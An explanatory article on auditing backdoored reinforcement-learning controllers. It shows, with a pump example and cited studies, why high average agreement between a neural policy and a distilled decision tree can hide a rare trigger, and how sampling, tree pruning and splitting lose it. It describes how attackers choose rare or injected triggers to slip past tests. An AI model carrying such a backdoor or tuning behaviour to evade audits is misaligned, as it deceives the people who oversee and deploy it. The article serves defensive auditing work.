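# Why average distillation fidelity hides backdoor behavior at rare trigger states

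## What is a backdoored controller, and what is a surrogate of it meant to show?

A controller is the part of a machine that uses sensor readings to determine what the machine does next, such as whether a pump runs, how far a valve opens, or which way a robot steers. Engineers still often write a controller's rules by hand, but increasingly they train a neural network instead. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulation of the system and a training program adjusts it toward the actions that earn more reward. Such networks can control a machine very well, but they are almost unreadable because everything they have learned is stored in thousands or millions of numerical weights.

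A neural network controller received from somebody else may carry a backdoor, which is behavior that someone planted during training and that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. One way to check is to copy the network into a model that a person can read, such as a decision tree, and report how often the two choose the same action. Even 99.9% agreement may not show that the tree reproduces a backdoor, because the figure is an average over ordinary operation, and an attacker has every reason to keep the backdoor from appearing there.

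### Policies, states and a pump

A controller chooses actions using its policy π, a function that takes a state s and returns an action π(s). Here, a state is the set of sensor readings the policy receives at one moment. Actions can be discrete, such as turning a pump on or off, or continuous, such as setting a motor's speed. Some states occur constantly and others almost never, and the nominal state distribution d gives how often each one occurs when the system runs normally.

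Suppose a network controls a pump that drains a tank. It reads two sensors, tank level x and temperature y, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It should run the pump when x is at least 0.5 and leave it off otherwise, regardless of temperature. But the network has a backdoor. It follows the rule everywhere except in one small box, where x is between 0.90 and 0.92 and y is between 0.10 and 0.12. In that box it switches the pump off, even though the tank is about 90% full.

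The box is the trigger region, the set of states in which the backdoor acts. Its trigger mass, p, is the probability that a state drawn from a given sampling distribution lies inside it, and p can vary greatly with the choice of distribution. The box covers 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the square of possible readings, so p is 0.0004 under uniform sampling. In normal running, the tank is hardly ever that full and that cold at once, so under the nominal distribution p is one in a million, lower by a factor of 400.

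### Two kinds of trigger

Backdoors become a risk when one group trains a policy and another runs it, or when an outsider has tampered with the training. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, describe a defender who has the trained network, including its weights, and an untampered copy of the environment, but does not know whether there is a trigger, what it is or what it does. Most auditors are in this position. The tampering can happen outside the auditor's own computers. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, showed that a backdoor can come from an untrusted simulator and carry over to real robotic hardware.

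Some triggers are states that the plant can reach by itself. In *Backdoors in DRL* (deep reinforcement learning), Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) call these in-distribution triggers, because they occur within the policy's training, testing and deployment data. The pump's box is an example, since a tank can be 91% full of cold water, and an attacker with access to the inflow could cause this without touching any electronics.

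Out-of-distribution triggers are inputs that the network accepts but that normal operation does not produce. To use one, an attacker generally has to alter the signal between the sensor and the network. For the pump, that would mean replacing the true readings with a pair that the tank never produces. Such a trigger has zero nominal mass, so it will not appear however long the pump runs normally.

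Both kinds of trigger have drawbacks for the attacker. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that injected triggers are easy for a network to learn and easy to hide from testers, but require access to the signal path that is unrealistic for most systems. An in-distribution trigger is easier to set off on purpose, but it can also turn up in a test or go off in use before the attacker wants it to. A frequent one would also lower the scores that persuade a buyer to accept the network. These risks push attackers toward rare states.

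An attacker can largely choose how rare a trigger is. In one of the grid environments that Ashcraft and colleagues built, the trigger is a particular coloring of nine wall squares, each of which can be any of six colors. There are 6⁹ = 10,077,696 such colorings, so if all colors are equally likely, the trigger appears by chance in about one episode (one run of the task from start to finish) in ten million. A variant with three squares has only 216 colorings, so its trigger would show up in testing quite soon. One in a million is therefore not an extreme assumption for the pump.

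The boundary between the two kinds of trigger is not sharp, and Ashcraft and colleagues concede that nobody has defined it rigorously. Vyas and colleagues require an in-distribution trigger to fit the expected data, be exceedingly rare in nature and be something an attacker can bring about on purpose. Their example, from the video game Breakout, is a single tile missing from the wall. The screen looks ordinary, but the game's mechanics do not produce it in practice. Its nominal mass, p, is about as close to zero as that of an injected signal, so p is more useful than the two categories to an auditor who works from samples.

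The trigger region is also a property of the trained network, so it can extend beyond the trigger the attacker intended. In the colored-wall environment, Ashcraft and colleagues often saw backdoored agents misbehave when the exact pattern was absent, particularly when the walls resembled it.

### How backdoored policies score in ordinary tests

The main experiments of Ashcraft and colleagues show that ordinary performance reveals little about whether an agent has a backdoor. In LavaWorld, an agent has to cross a small grid to a goal square without stepping into lava, and it sees only the seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it. The trigger is a numerical change to that observation, which is meant to make the backdoored agent walk into the lava. The experiments compared 60 clean and 60 backdoored policies that used a convolutional network, a type common in image processing. The clean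 policies reached the goal in 98% of episodes, and the backdoored ones reached it in 99% when the trigger was absent. When the trigger was present, the backdoored policies entered the lava in 98% of episodes.

LavaWorld's trigger is injected. The pattern is much the same in the other three environments, whose triggers can occur in normal data.

| Environment | Actions | Trigger | Clean policies, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger present |
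|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | discrete | injected | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | discrete | within normal data | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Colorful Memory | discrete | within normal data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | continuous | within normal data | 99% | 98% | 98% |

*Success rates from Ashcraft and colleagues; the two LavaWorld rows are for convolutional networks. In the last column, success means doing what the attacker wanted.*

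The first three rows somewhat overstate how reliably the attack works. In LavaWorld, training of a backdoored policy stopped once it had passed 98% without the trigger and 95% with it, so the table partly reflects that stopping rule. The next two rows include only networks that had met a similar threshold. Planting the backdoor failed fairly often in a wider set of LavaWorld runs, where 242 of 450 backdoored networks reached 95% with the trigger present. Whether or not it worked, scores on the ordinary task looked normal, with 419 of the 450 reaching 95%, compared with 415 of 450 clean networks.

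The last row matters more, and its setup is the closest to a physical controller. A three-wheeled robot senses its surroundings by laser ranging and has to reach a green circle while avoiding a red one, using continuous actions that drive its two front wheels independently. Blocks move around the scene, and when two of them are in certain positions around the robot, the backdoored policy drives it toward the red circle. Ashcraft and colleagues trained 80 networks on this task, half of them backdoored, and did not filter them by success. With the trigger present, clean networks went to the red circle in only 3% to 4% of episodes, compared with 98% for backdoored ones, so the blocks alone do not explain the behavior.

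### Surrogates and average fidelity

If test scores cannot distinguish the two kinds of network, an auditor may try to inspect the decision rule itself. A surrogate, written π̂, is a simpler, readable model trained to copy a policy. In this training, called distillation, the auditor collects states, records the policy's action in each one, and fits the simpler model to those state-action pairs. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests such as "is x below 0.5?" that ends in a leaf that gives the action.

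A state on which surrogate and policy choose different actions is a disagreement. For discrete actions, average fidelity is the share of sampled states without one:

F = Σ d(s) · 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

The sum runs over all states, and the bracket equals 1 where the actions match and 0 where they differ. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines the complement, a disagreement rate that weights each state by how often the original policy visits it, with later visits discounted. A disagreement in a state that the original policy never visits therefore adds nothing to the rate.

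Where actions are continuous, exact matches are rare and the natural measure is the average size of the error. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, use the mean squared error:

E = Σ d(s) · (π(s) − π̂(s))²

with an integral in place of the sum when the states are continuous too. A lower E means higher fidelity. In practice an auditor computes neither sum exactly and takes the average over a finite sample of states.

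In the pump example, a tree with the single test "is x at least 0.5?" and two leaves, run and off, disagrees with the backdoored network only inside the box, so its average fidelity under the nominal distribution is 99.9999%.

Fidelity differs from performance, which is how well the surrogate controls the plant itself. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure both, along with the number of parameters as a proxy for readability. They find that a lower error does not reliably improve performance, because small deviations add up and lead the plant to different states. An auditor who wants to know what the network does needs fidelity. Good performance is weaker evidence, because a clean rule and a backdoored one both keep the tank from overflowing nearly every day.

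### How VIPER extracts a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known recipe for this kind of distillation. VIPER adapts DAgger, an older imitation learning method, and repeats five steps.

1. Roll out a controller and record the states that it visits. In the first round this is the network. In every later round it is the tree from the round before.
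2. Label each recorded state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to a pool that keeps everything from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the pool, with some states more likely to be drawn than others.
5. Fit a decision tree to that training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in validation. Letting the tree choose actions during training matters because an imperfect copy makes mistakes that take it to states the network would have avoided. A tree trained only on the states the network visits would have no examples of those states.

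The weights in step 4 are what sets VIPER apart. Write V(s) for the total reward that the network can expect from state s onward, and Q(s,a) for the total if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where the minimum is over all available actions. It measures how much there is to lose by doing the worst possible thing. Put some invented numbers on the pump. With the tank nearly full, V might be 100 and the Q of switching off 20, because the tank then overflows, and the weight is 80. Near x = 0.5 the wrong action costs little, since the controller can correct it a moment later; if its Q is 98, the weight is 2. VIPER is then forty times as likely to draw the first state as the second. For networks that come without a Q function, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action.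 The weights rank states by the reward at stake, which need not single out a trigger.

The weights make the trees smaller. On the video game Pong, with the screen reduced to seven numbers, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took a tree of three nodes, the same size as the single-test tree for the pump. But the tree for a simulated running robot with continuous actions had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read in one sitting.

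VIPER is still a standard point of comparison. *DiPRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable programs, reports that the VIPER tree matched its network at balancing the pole. The tree scored lower than the network on two other tasks: 164 against 283 at landing a simulated spacecraft, and 0.55 against 0.97 at finding a key and opening a door.

Much of the newer work changes the form of the readable model. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues allow each test to combine several readings, put a linear formula in each leaf and then merge neighboring leaves. On one simple task, two rules perform as well as the network. Garrido-Merchán produces an ordered list of logical rules that runs as a Prolog program. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) divides the states into regions with a simple policy in each, and *Interpretable reinforcement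 learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes an extracted tree step by step. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) instead changes the training signal, weighting imitation by how much better one action is than the alternatives, an idea close to VIPER's.

The states used to fit a surrogate are still mostly ones the policy visits. *ReShap* (2026) records every state on the policy's own runs and fits its models to all of them. Two other methods cover a slightly wider range of states. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cluster the visited states and sample around the cluster centers with random noise, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) disturbs the controller's actions during data collection to push the system close to failure. Garrido-Merchán is the exception and could query the network in all 16,944 reachable states of a small grid world,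 but the states of a plant with continuous sensors cannot be listed this way.

### What the auditor hopes to read

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which extends VIPER to several agents, gives the usual reasons for wanting a tree. A person can keep a whole small tree in mind, explain its parts separately, and check it for stated properties. For this reason, the paper limits its trees to six levels of tests.

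A reader can also follow one state's path through the tree from the first test to the leaf. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distill a policy into a tree, extract the path for a given state and have a language model put it into plain words. In one example, a rescue robot passes by rubble. The tree path for that state contains only tests for unexplored rooms, so the reader can infer that the robot is exploring for now. People who received such explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately. Zhang and colleagues note that the path approximates the policy's reasoning and is not a causal model of it.

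The clearest advantage of trees is that they are easier to check. For five states in Pong, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the readings could shift before the tree changed its action, which took under three seconds per state. On a comparable neural network, a verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

For the pump, a fully faithful tree would reveal the backdoor. It needs five tests: one at x = 0.5, then two on x and two on y to bound the box. The leaf for the box is marked "off" in the middle of the region where the pump should run, and any engineer would ask why the tree tests temperature there at all.

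That hope assumes that what is true of the tree is also true of the network, which the literature on extraction often does not need to assume. Bastani and colleagues want a tree that can replace the network, and Milani and colleagues say they intend to deploy their trees. For that purpose, the tree only has to be a good controller. An auditor leaves the network in place and treats the tree as evidence about it, so any difference between the two matters. VIPER's own results include such a difference. In a simplified version of Pong, verification showed that the extracted tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether it had others.

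A backdoor is the reverse case, a fault in the network that the tree may lack. An auditor with the single-test tree for the pump can prove that the tree runs the pump whenever x is at least 0.5, but the network does not always do so.

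## Why does average fidelity stay high when the trigger region is missed?

Average fidelity weights states by how often they occur, so a state that occurs once in a million readings can lower the score by at most one millionth, even if the surrogate gets it wrong. The pump's single-test tree had no other faults, so its score fell short of 100% by exactly the trigger mass. Surrogates of real networks also make mistakes in ordinary states, and these mistakes are usually thousands of times more common than trigger states.

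### Ordinary errors outweigh the trigger

Let e be the disagreement rate outside the trigger region and t the rate inside it. A sampled state lies outside with probability 1 − p and inside with probability p, so the overall disagreement rate is (1 − p)e + p·t, and

F = 1 − (1 − p)e − p·t

When the surrogate lacks the backdoor entirely, t is 1 or close to it. But the formula multiplies t by p, so when p is tiny, even total disagreement inside the region barely changes F.

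*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reports a realistic value for e, 2.1%, for trees copied from networks that steer a team of drones. Those networks have no backdoor, but suppose one did, with p at one in a million and t at 1. F would then be 97.8999%, compared with 97.9% if the surrogate did no worse inside the trigger region than elsewhere. The difference is p(t − e), or 0.000098 percentage points.

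Farooq and Iqbal measured fidelity on 20,000 states, which at 2.1% means about 420 disagreements. The sampling error, the typical gap between a measured rate and the true one, is

√(e(1 − e)/n) = √(0.021 × 0.979 / 20,000) ≈ 0.001

or about 20 states either way. That is roughly a thousand times the drop that the trigger causes. An auditor would need about 21 billion test states to bring the sampling error down to the size of the drop, and would still have to know what the score would have been without the trigger.

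Many surrogates have a much larger e. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used a tree with 100 leaves to copy a network that switches connections in a power grid. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Agreement rose to 99.9% under a looser criterion based on the top three actions instead of only the first. Such a criterion can also lower t, because if the network ranks the harmful action first and the ordinary one second in a trigger state, the surrogate's ordinary action counts as a match. The pump has only two actions, so a top-two criterion would give every surrogate 100%.

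The arithmetic is much the same for continuous actions. The mean squared error is (1 − p) times the average squared error outside the trigger region plus p times the average inside. Suppose the pump had a speed between 0 and 1 and the backdoor cut it from full speed to nothing. A surrogate that missed this would have a squared error of 1 in the trigger region, which would add only one millionth to the mean squared error. If the surrogate could only set the speed in steps of 0.1, rounding would add about 0.1²/12, or 0.0008. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* uses a tree with this kind of rounding error, because the tree replaces continuous torques with a fixed set of levels. The paper also reports a correlation between the tree's actions and the network's, but a one-in-a-million state has hardly more influence on a correlation over the same sampled states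 than on the mean squared error.

Fidelity is normally defined as an average. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the formulas in use and gives the general one as the average loss over a set of inputs, where the loss can be any measure of the difference between two outputs. For a different property, how much an explanation changes when its input does, the paper also describes measures that take a maximum. It notes that a few isolated points can determine such a maximum and presents averaging as the way to avoid this. Averaging suits someone who wants to know how a method usually behaves, but an auditor looking for a backdoor wants to find the isolated points, and so has reason to measure maximum deviation as well.

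### How many states it takes to hit the trigger

An auditor can also look at the disagreements one by one. A single state from the pump's box, with the tank 91% full and the network switching the pump off, might be enough to raise suspicion. This can help only if the test set contains at least one trigger state.

One sampled state misses the trigger region with probability 1 − p. If the states are independent draws, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one hit is

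1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 20,000 states from the pump's nominal distribution has about a 2% chance of including at least one trigger state. For a 95% chance, n must be ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is very close to 3/p when p is small. The pump therefore needs about 3 million states.

| Sampled states | Chance of at least one trigger state (p = one in a million) | 95% upper limit on the mass of an event that never occurred |
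|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2% | 0.00015 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.00003 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.000003 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 0.000001 |

Looking at individual disagreements requires far fewer states than looking at the average (3 million instead of 21 billion), but it is a lot of work. If e is 2.1%, the auditor has to recognize, on average, three disagreements from the trigger region among about 63,000 ordinary ones in those 3 million states.

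The formula also assumes independent draws, but consecutive readings in a running plant's log are not independent. Suppose the pump's controller takes one reading a second and the tank stays in the box for a minute each time it enters. A mass of one in a million then means one visit about every 60 million seconds, or 1.9 years. A continuous log of 3 million readings covers 35 days and has about a 5% chance of including a visit, not the 95% the formula gives. The auditor would need nearly six years of logs to reach 95%. Sixty readings from one visit are barely more useful than one, so the number of separate visits matters more than the number of readings.

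### What an absence of disagreements can prove

The same calculation also limits how much disagreement an auditor may have missed. Suppose the surrogate and the policy agree on all n sampled states. If the states where they disagree had a total mass of 3/n or more, a sample with no disagreements would occur at most about 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the mass is below 3/n.

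Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is common in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use it when they read of an operation with no recorded complications in more than 30 patients. With 20,000 states the limit is 0.00015, or 150 times the mass of the pump's trigger, so perfect agreement on all of them would still be compatible with the backdoor.

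A larger sample lowers the limit but never brings it to zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.005. There is about a 0.7% chance that the event never occurs in 1,000 trials, in which case the usual estimate of its probability is exactly zero. According to the paper, a long enough run without the event can support a claim that its probability is below a stated tolerance, but not that the event is impossible. For an auditor, the tolerance would have to be below the mass of the smallest trigger worth worrying about, which nobody knows in advance.

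The rule of three requires a count of zero, so it can't be applied directly to a surrogate with 420 disagreements. The auditor could inspect all 420, decide that each is an ordinary copying error, and apply the rule to disagreements caused by a backdoor, of which there were none. The limit would then depend on the accuracy of the inspection. It would also apply to the product p·t, not p itself, so if the surrogate matched the network in half of the trigger region, the limit on p would be twice as high.

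The auditor can instead divide the pump's square of readings into 2,500 boxes, each 0.02 by 0.02, and check which ones the sample never reached. If one box chosen in advance gets no visits in n samples, its probability mass is below 3/n with 95% confidence. But the auditor wants a limit that holds for all the unvisited boxes at once, and with so many boxes it is much more likely that at least one has a larger mass and was missed by chance. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses this kind of problem, where many possible outcomes are absent from a sample. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error among the 2,500 boxes, which raises the limit from 3/n to about 10.8/n, or 0.00054 for 20,000 sampled states.

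A more basic difficulty with applying any of this to a backdoor is that the people who built the system may have adapted it to the length of the test. Reliability engineers use the same binomial calculation to decide how many failure-free runs a component needs before they certify it, but a component does not adapt to the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that developers have already calibrated a system to pass. The rule of three remains valid in that case, since it makes no assumption about where p came from. However, people often go on to infer from "below 0.00015" that p is "probably far below, or zero", and that inference fails when the system was built to pass. If an attacker expects a test of about that size, an auditor should expect a p just small enough to pass.

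A good track record doesn't rule out rare failures either. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines road-test results for autonomous vehicles with the confidence that engineers had before the test. It concedes that even extensive historical evidence could not distinguish systems without design faults from systems whose faults cause failures only very rarely. If a supplier's last ten controllers ran without incident, they may still contain triggers that nobody has set off.

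### Triggers that normal operation never produces

For an injected trigger, p can be exactly zero under the nominal distribution. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that mobile network operators buy from outside vendors to manage radio traffic. Each controller receives 160 numbers, the last 20 values of eight measurements such as data rate and signal strength. The attacker adds the trigger to these numbers in directions along which normal measurements hardly vary. In this threat model, the backdoored policy agrees with the clean one on every state that normal operation can produce.

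When p = 0, fidelity is F = 1 − e for any t, so the surrogate could be wrong about the entire trigger region without lowering its fidelity. The chance of sampling that region is also zero for every n, so no number of nominal samples would find the trigger. The rule of three still holds, because zero is below 3/n, but it doesn't help with detection.

Uddin and colleagues include exact agreement in normal operation in their definition of the attacker, but they did not measure it. Trained networks may not agree exactly. For example, some of the agents that Ashcraft and colleagues trained misbehaved when the walls only resembled the trigger pattern. Such spillover gives an auditor slightly more states in which to detect the backdoor, but it would be unwise to count on it. When Vyas and colleagues tested a clean and a backdoored agent on 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both succeeded about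 95% of the time.

### Uniform samples and grids

An auditor who has the network can give it any readings within its input range and see what action it returns, without waiting for the plant to produce those readings. The auditor can therefore choose the sampling distribution, which changes p.

Uniform sampling makes the pump's trigger fairly easy to hit. The box covers 0.0004 of the square, so about 3/0.0004 = 7,500 queries give a 95% chance of hitting it, compared with 3 million under the nominal distribution. Uniform sampling can also reach injected triggers if they lie inside the sampled ranges. Average fidelity is still a poor guide, since the single-test tree scores 99.96% under uniform sampling, but a list of the tree's disagreements over those 7,500 queries would include about three from the box.

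This advantage depends on the pump having only two sensors. A trigger that confines six sensors to 2% of their range each has a uniform mass of 0.02⁶, or 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹, so a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 47 billion queries. A small network that answers a million queries a second could finish these in about 13 hours, but with ten sensors the same hardware would need some 9,000 years. For a state of 160 numbers, even confining each number to the upper half of its range gives a region with a uniform mass of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Under the nominal distribution, the number of sensors has no direct effect on p, since the readings may all move together. A region can therefore be rarer under uniform sampling than in normal running.

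Fidelity depends on the chosen input distribution, so a score means little without it. In their work on explaining single predictions, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) define fidelity error as an expectation under a distribution that the user supplies. One parameter moves that distribution from uniform over all inputs to tightly concentrated around the input being explained. The pump's single-test tree has a fidelity of 99.9999% under the nominal distribution, 99.96% under the uniform one and 0% under one that draws only from the box.

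Uniform sampling can also use a grid of evenly spaced states. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) scored trees this way on two standard control problems. In the first, an underpowered car has to get up a hill, and the state is its position and speed. They divided each into 100 steps, which gives 10,000 states. The second, balancing a pole on a cart, has four state variables, and they divided each into ten steps, which also gives 10,000 states. A grid wasn't feasible for a racing game that the controller sees as a 96 by 96 pixel image, so they measured agreement on a validation set taken from recorded play instead.

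Whether a grid includes a trigger depends on the grid's spacing and limits. With 100 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 for each of the pump's sensors, four of the 10,000 grid points fall in the trigger box. With ten values for each sensor, the grid has no points between x = 0.89 and x = 1.00 and misses the box. Repeating the test would not help, because the grid uses the same 100 points every time, whereas random draws have some chance of hitting the box on each attempt. In the pole problem, Dahlin and colleagues restricted both velocities to between −0.05 and 0.05, although the velocities can take any value, so a trigger at higher speeds would have had zero mass.

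In the pole problem, Dahlin and colleagues found that fidelity did not track performance well for some of their trees, and they suggest that many states in their grid rarely occur in actual runs. Disagreements in such states are noise to someone choosing a replacement controller, but covering those states is the main reason to use a grid when looking for a backdoor.

### A worked case with 97.9% fidelity

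Farooq and Iqbal go further than most in checking whether results for a surrogate carry over to the network, so their paper is a good example of what average fidelity doesn't settle. In their main setting, five drones search for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid and exchange short coded messages. Each drone's network chooses whether to stay put or move in one of four directions. Farooq and Iqbal collected 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and fitted a tree with about 1,800 internal nodes to each drone's policy. On 20,000 held-out pairs, the trees matched the networks 97.9% of the time, give or take 1.2 points across five training runs.

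Much of that score depends on the trees' inputs. Trees that used only the drones' 14 raw readings reached 78.2% fidelity. Adding computed quantities, such as the distance to the nearest target, the messages received and the time remaining, raised fidelity to 97.9%. That is a gain of nearly 20 percentage points, while missing a trigger with a mass of one in a million lowers fidelity by a ten-thousandth of one point.

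They then ran the trees through a model checker, a program that computes the probability of specified events. Of the 18 properties it tested, 16 met their thresholds, including all five about safety. The computed probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. To get this figure, they also had to model the uncertainty at the trees' leaves.

Farooq and Iqbal also found that, of the 2.1% of states on which tree and network disagreed, 68% were in crowded conditions, where a drone had at least three others within communication range. Only 7% were within two cells of another drone. They take this as the reason the safety results carried over better than those for finding targets. But the error rate near other drones also depends on how many of all the states were that close. In a test set of 20,000, 7% of the disagreements is about 29 states. If 7% of all states were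 within two cells of another drone, the trees would be wrong there as often as anywhere else. If only 1% were, they would be wrong there about 15% of the time.

The next step was to run the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compare the results with those the model checker had computed from the trees.

| Property | Computed from the trees | Measured on the networks | Half-width of 95% interval |
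|---|---|---|---|
| Some collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.09 |
| Leaving the area | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.26 |
| Keeping a safe distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.29 |
| At least one target found | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.25 |
| All targets found | 43.8% | 48.2% | 0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 0.68 |

*Results from Farooq and Iqbal; the half-widths are in percentage points.*

The paper describes the safety differences as within the 95% intervals, but each is larger than the half-width listed beside it. The excess is slight for collisions and for leaving the area, but the difference for keeping a safe distance is 0.6 points, about twice the half-width of 0.29. The differences are therefore probably not sampling noise. But they are small, and in every row the networks did better than the trees' results had suggested. This is decent evidence that the safety results carry over to the networks during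 ordinary operation.

The check is much weaker evidence about a backdoor. It measures the network's performance in 10,000 ordinary episodes, and an event that occurs in none of them could still occur in up to 0.03% of episodes. Ashcraft and colleagues' trigger, a pattern of nine colored wall squares, forms in about one episode in ten million, so it would have a 0.1% chance of appearing in the sample. Collisions happened in about 20 of the 10,000 episodes, with an interval of nine either way, so even if the trigger appeared once and caused a collision, the extra collision would be hard to notice.

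Farooq and Iqbal also give a mathematical guarantee. Let p̂ be the probability of a bad event computed from the tree, ε the tree's overall disagreement rate (1 − F) and H the number of steps in an episode. The true probability for the network is then at most

p̂ + H·ε

A bound like this holds because a tree and a network that start from the same state stay on the same path as long as they choose the same actions. They disagree at each step with probability ε on average, so the chance of any disagreement in H steps is at most H·ε. The outcomes can differ only in episodes where they disagree.

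With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, H·ε is 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous for practical parameters and say this is why they ran the 10,000 episodes. Even for their most accurate trees, which have about 4,200 nodes and 98.3% fidelity, H·ε would be 3.4.

To keep H·ε below 1% over 200 steps, ε has to be below 0.00005, which means a fidelity above 99.995%. That allows fewer than one disagreement per 20,000 states, while these trees had about 420 per 20,000. To establish that fidelity by the rule of three, the auditor would need to test about 60,000 independent states and find no disagreements. A readable tree is unlikely to copy a complicated network that closely.

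The pump's single-test tree copies its network that closely. Its ε is one in a million, and over 200 steps H·ε is 0.0002, so the chance that the backdoor makes any difference in an ordinary run of that length is at most 0.02%. This bound doesn't protect against an attacker, because ε is an average over ordinary states and filling the tank with cold water takes it outside them. Once the tank's state is in the box, the network switches the pump off every time.

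Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the starting positions used in training, which are random and uniform over the grid, and don't cover clustered starts, starts near the boundary or adversarial configurations. They do not claim conservative bounds, and they recommend also monitoring the system during operation. Their tools let a user repeat the verification with other starting positions without distilling the policy again, which is useful for a deployment with an unusual layout. But the repeated verification examines the same tree, so if the original samples missed a trigger and the tree lacks it, the tree will behave ordinarily even when started inside the trigger region.

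## How does a decision tree lose a trigger that was sampled?

A surrogate can lack a backdoor for two reasons. The first is that the sample contained no trigger states, in which case no method of fitting a tree could have recovered the backdoor. The second, called absorption, is that the sample contained trigger states labeled with the network's harmful action, but the tree still gives the ordinary action in those states. This happens because the trigger states share a leaf with many ordinary states, which determine the leaf's action.

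Absorption is rarely possible at the pump's nominal trigger mass, because 100,000 readings have only a 10% chance of including a trigger state. It matters more when the auditor samples more widely. A uniform sample of 100,000 states contains about 40 trigger states, and the tree can lose all of them.

### How CART chooses its splits

Bastani and colleagues and Farooq and Iqbal both fit their trees with CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a standard algorithm from the 1980s. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to a widely used software library's version, sets out the procedure. CART starts with all the samples in one node. For every sensor and every possible threshold, it divides the samples into a left and a right group and computes

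G = (n_L/n)·H(L) + (n_R/n)·H(R)

where n_L and n_R are the sizes of the groups, n is their sum, and H measures how mixed the actions in a group are. A common choice for H is Gini impurity, which for two actions is 2q(1 − q), with q the share of samples that have one of them. It is zero when all the actions in a group are the same. CART makes the cut with the lowest G and then repeats the search inside each group. It is a greedy algorithm, so it picks the best cut available at each step and never goes back to revise an earlier one.

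For the pump, the first cut is at x = 0.5, which separates nearly all the "run" samples from the "off" ones. Suppose 50,000 samples lie above that cut, 1,000 of them have x of at least 0.90, and five of those 1,000 are in the trigger box. A further cut at x = 0.90 lowers the remaining impurity by only 0.5%, because the five are a tiny minority even in the smaller group. Most of the gain comes from the last cuts around the box. If the auditor has set CART to stop whenever a single cut gains too little, it may stop before making those cuts.

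Choosing cuts by error count instead of impurity would be worse. The upper group has five errors before the cut at x = 0.90 and five after it, so the cut appears useless. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) calls this the node-splitting degradation problem. When both halves keep the parent's action, the measured gain is zero and the choice of cut becomes arbitrary. Impurity measures such as entropy and Gini avoid the problem.

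Without other limits, CART keeps splitting under either measure until the trigger samples have their own leaves. Absorption therefore comes mostly from limits people add to keep a tree small and readable.

### Pruning

One such limit is cost-complexity pruning, which grows a large tree and then removes the branches that contribute too little. It looks for the subtree T with the lowest value of

R_α(T) = R(T) + α·|T|

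where R(T) is the tree's error rate on the training sample, |T| is its number of leaves and α is a penalty per leaf that the user chooses.

Isolating the pump's box takes four cuts after the one at x = 0.5, and these turn one leaf into five. The branch adds four leaves, so it survives only if it lowers the error rate by more than 4α. If k of the n samples are in the box, the condition is

k/n > 4α

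With α = 0.0001 and 100,000 samples, k has to be more than 40. The expected number under the nominal distribution is 0.1.

A longer log of nominal data makes pruning more certain to remove the branch. As n grows, k/n approaches the trigger mass p, which is 0.000001, while 4α stays at 0.0004. To keep the branch, the auditor would have to set α below p/4, or 0.00000025, without knowing p. Under uniform sampling, p is 0.0004, which equals 4α, so the branch would survive in slightly less than half of samples.

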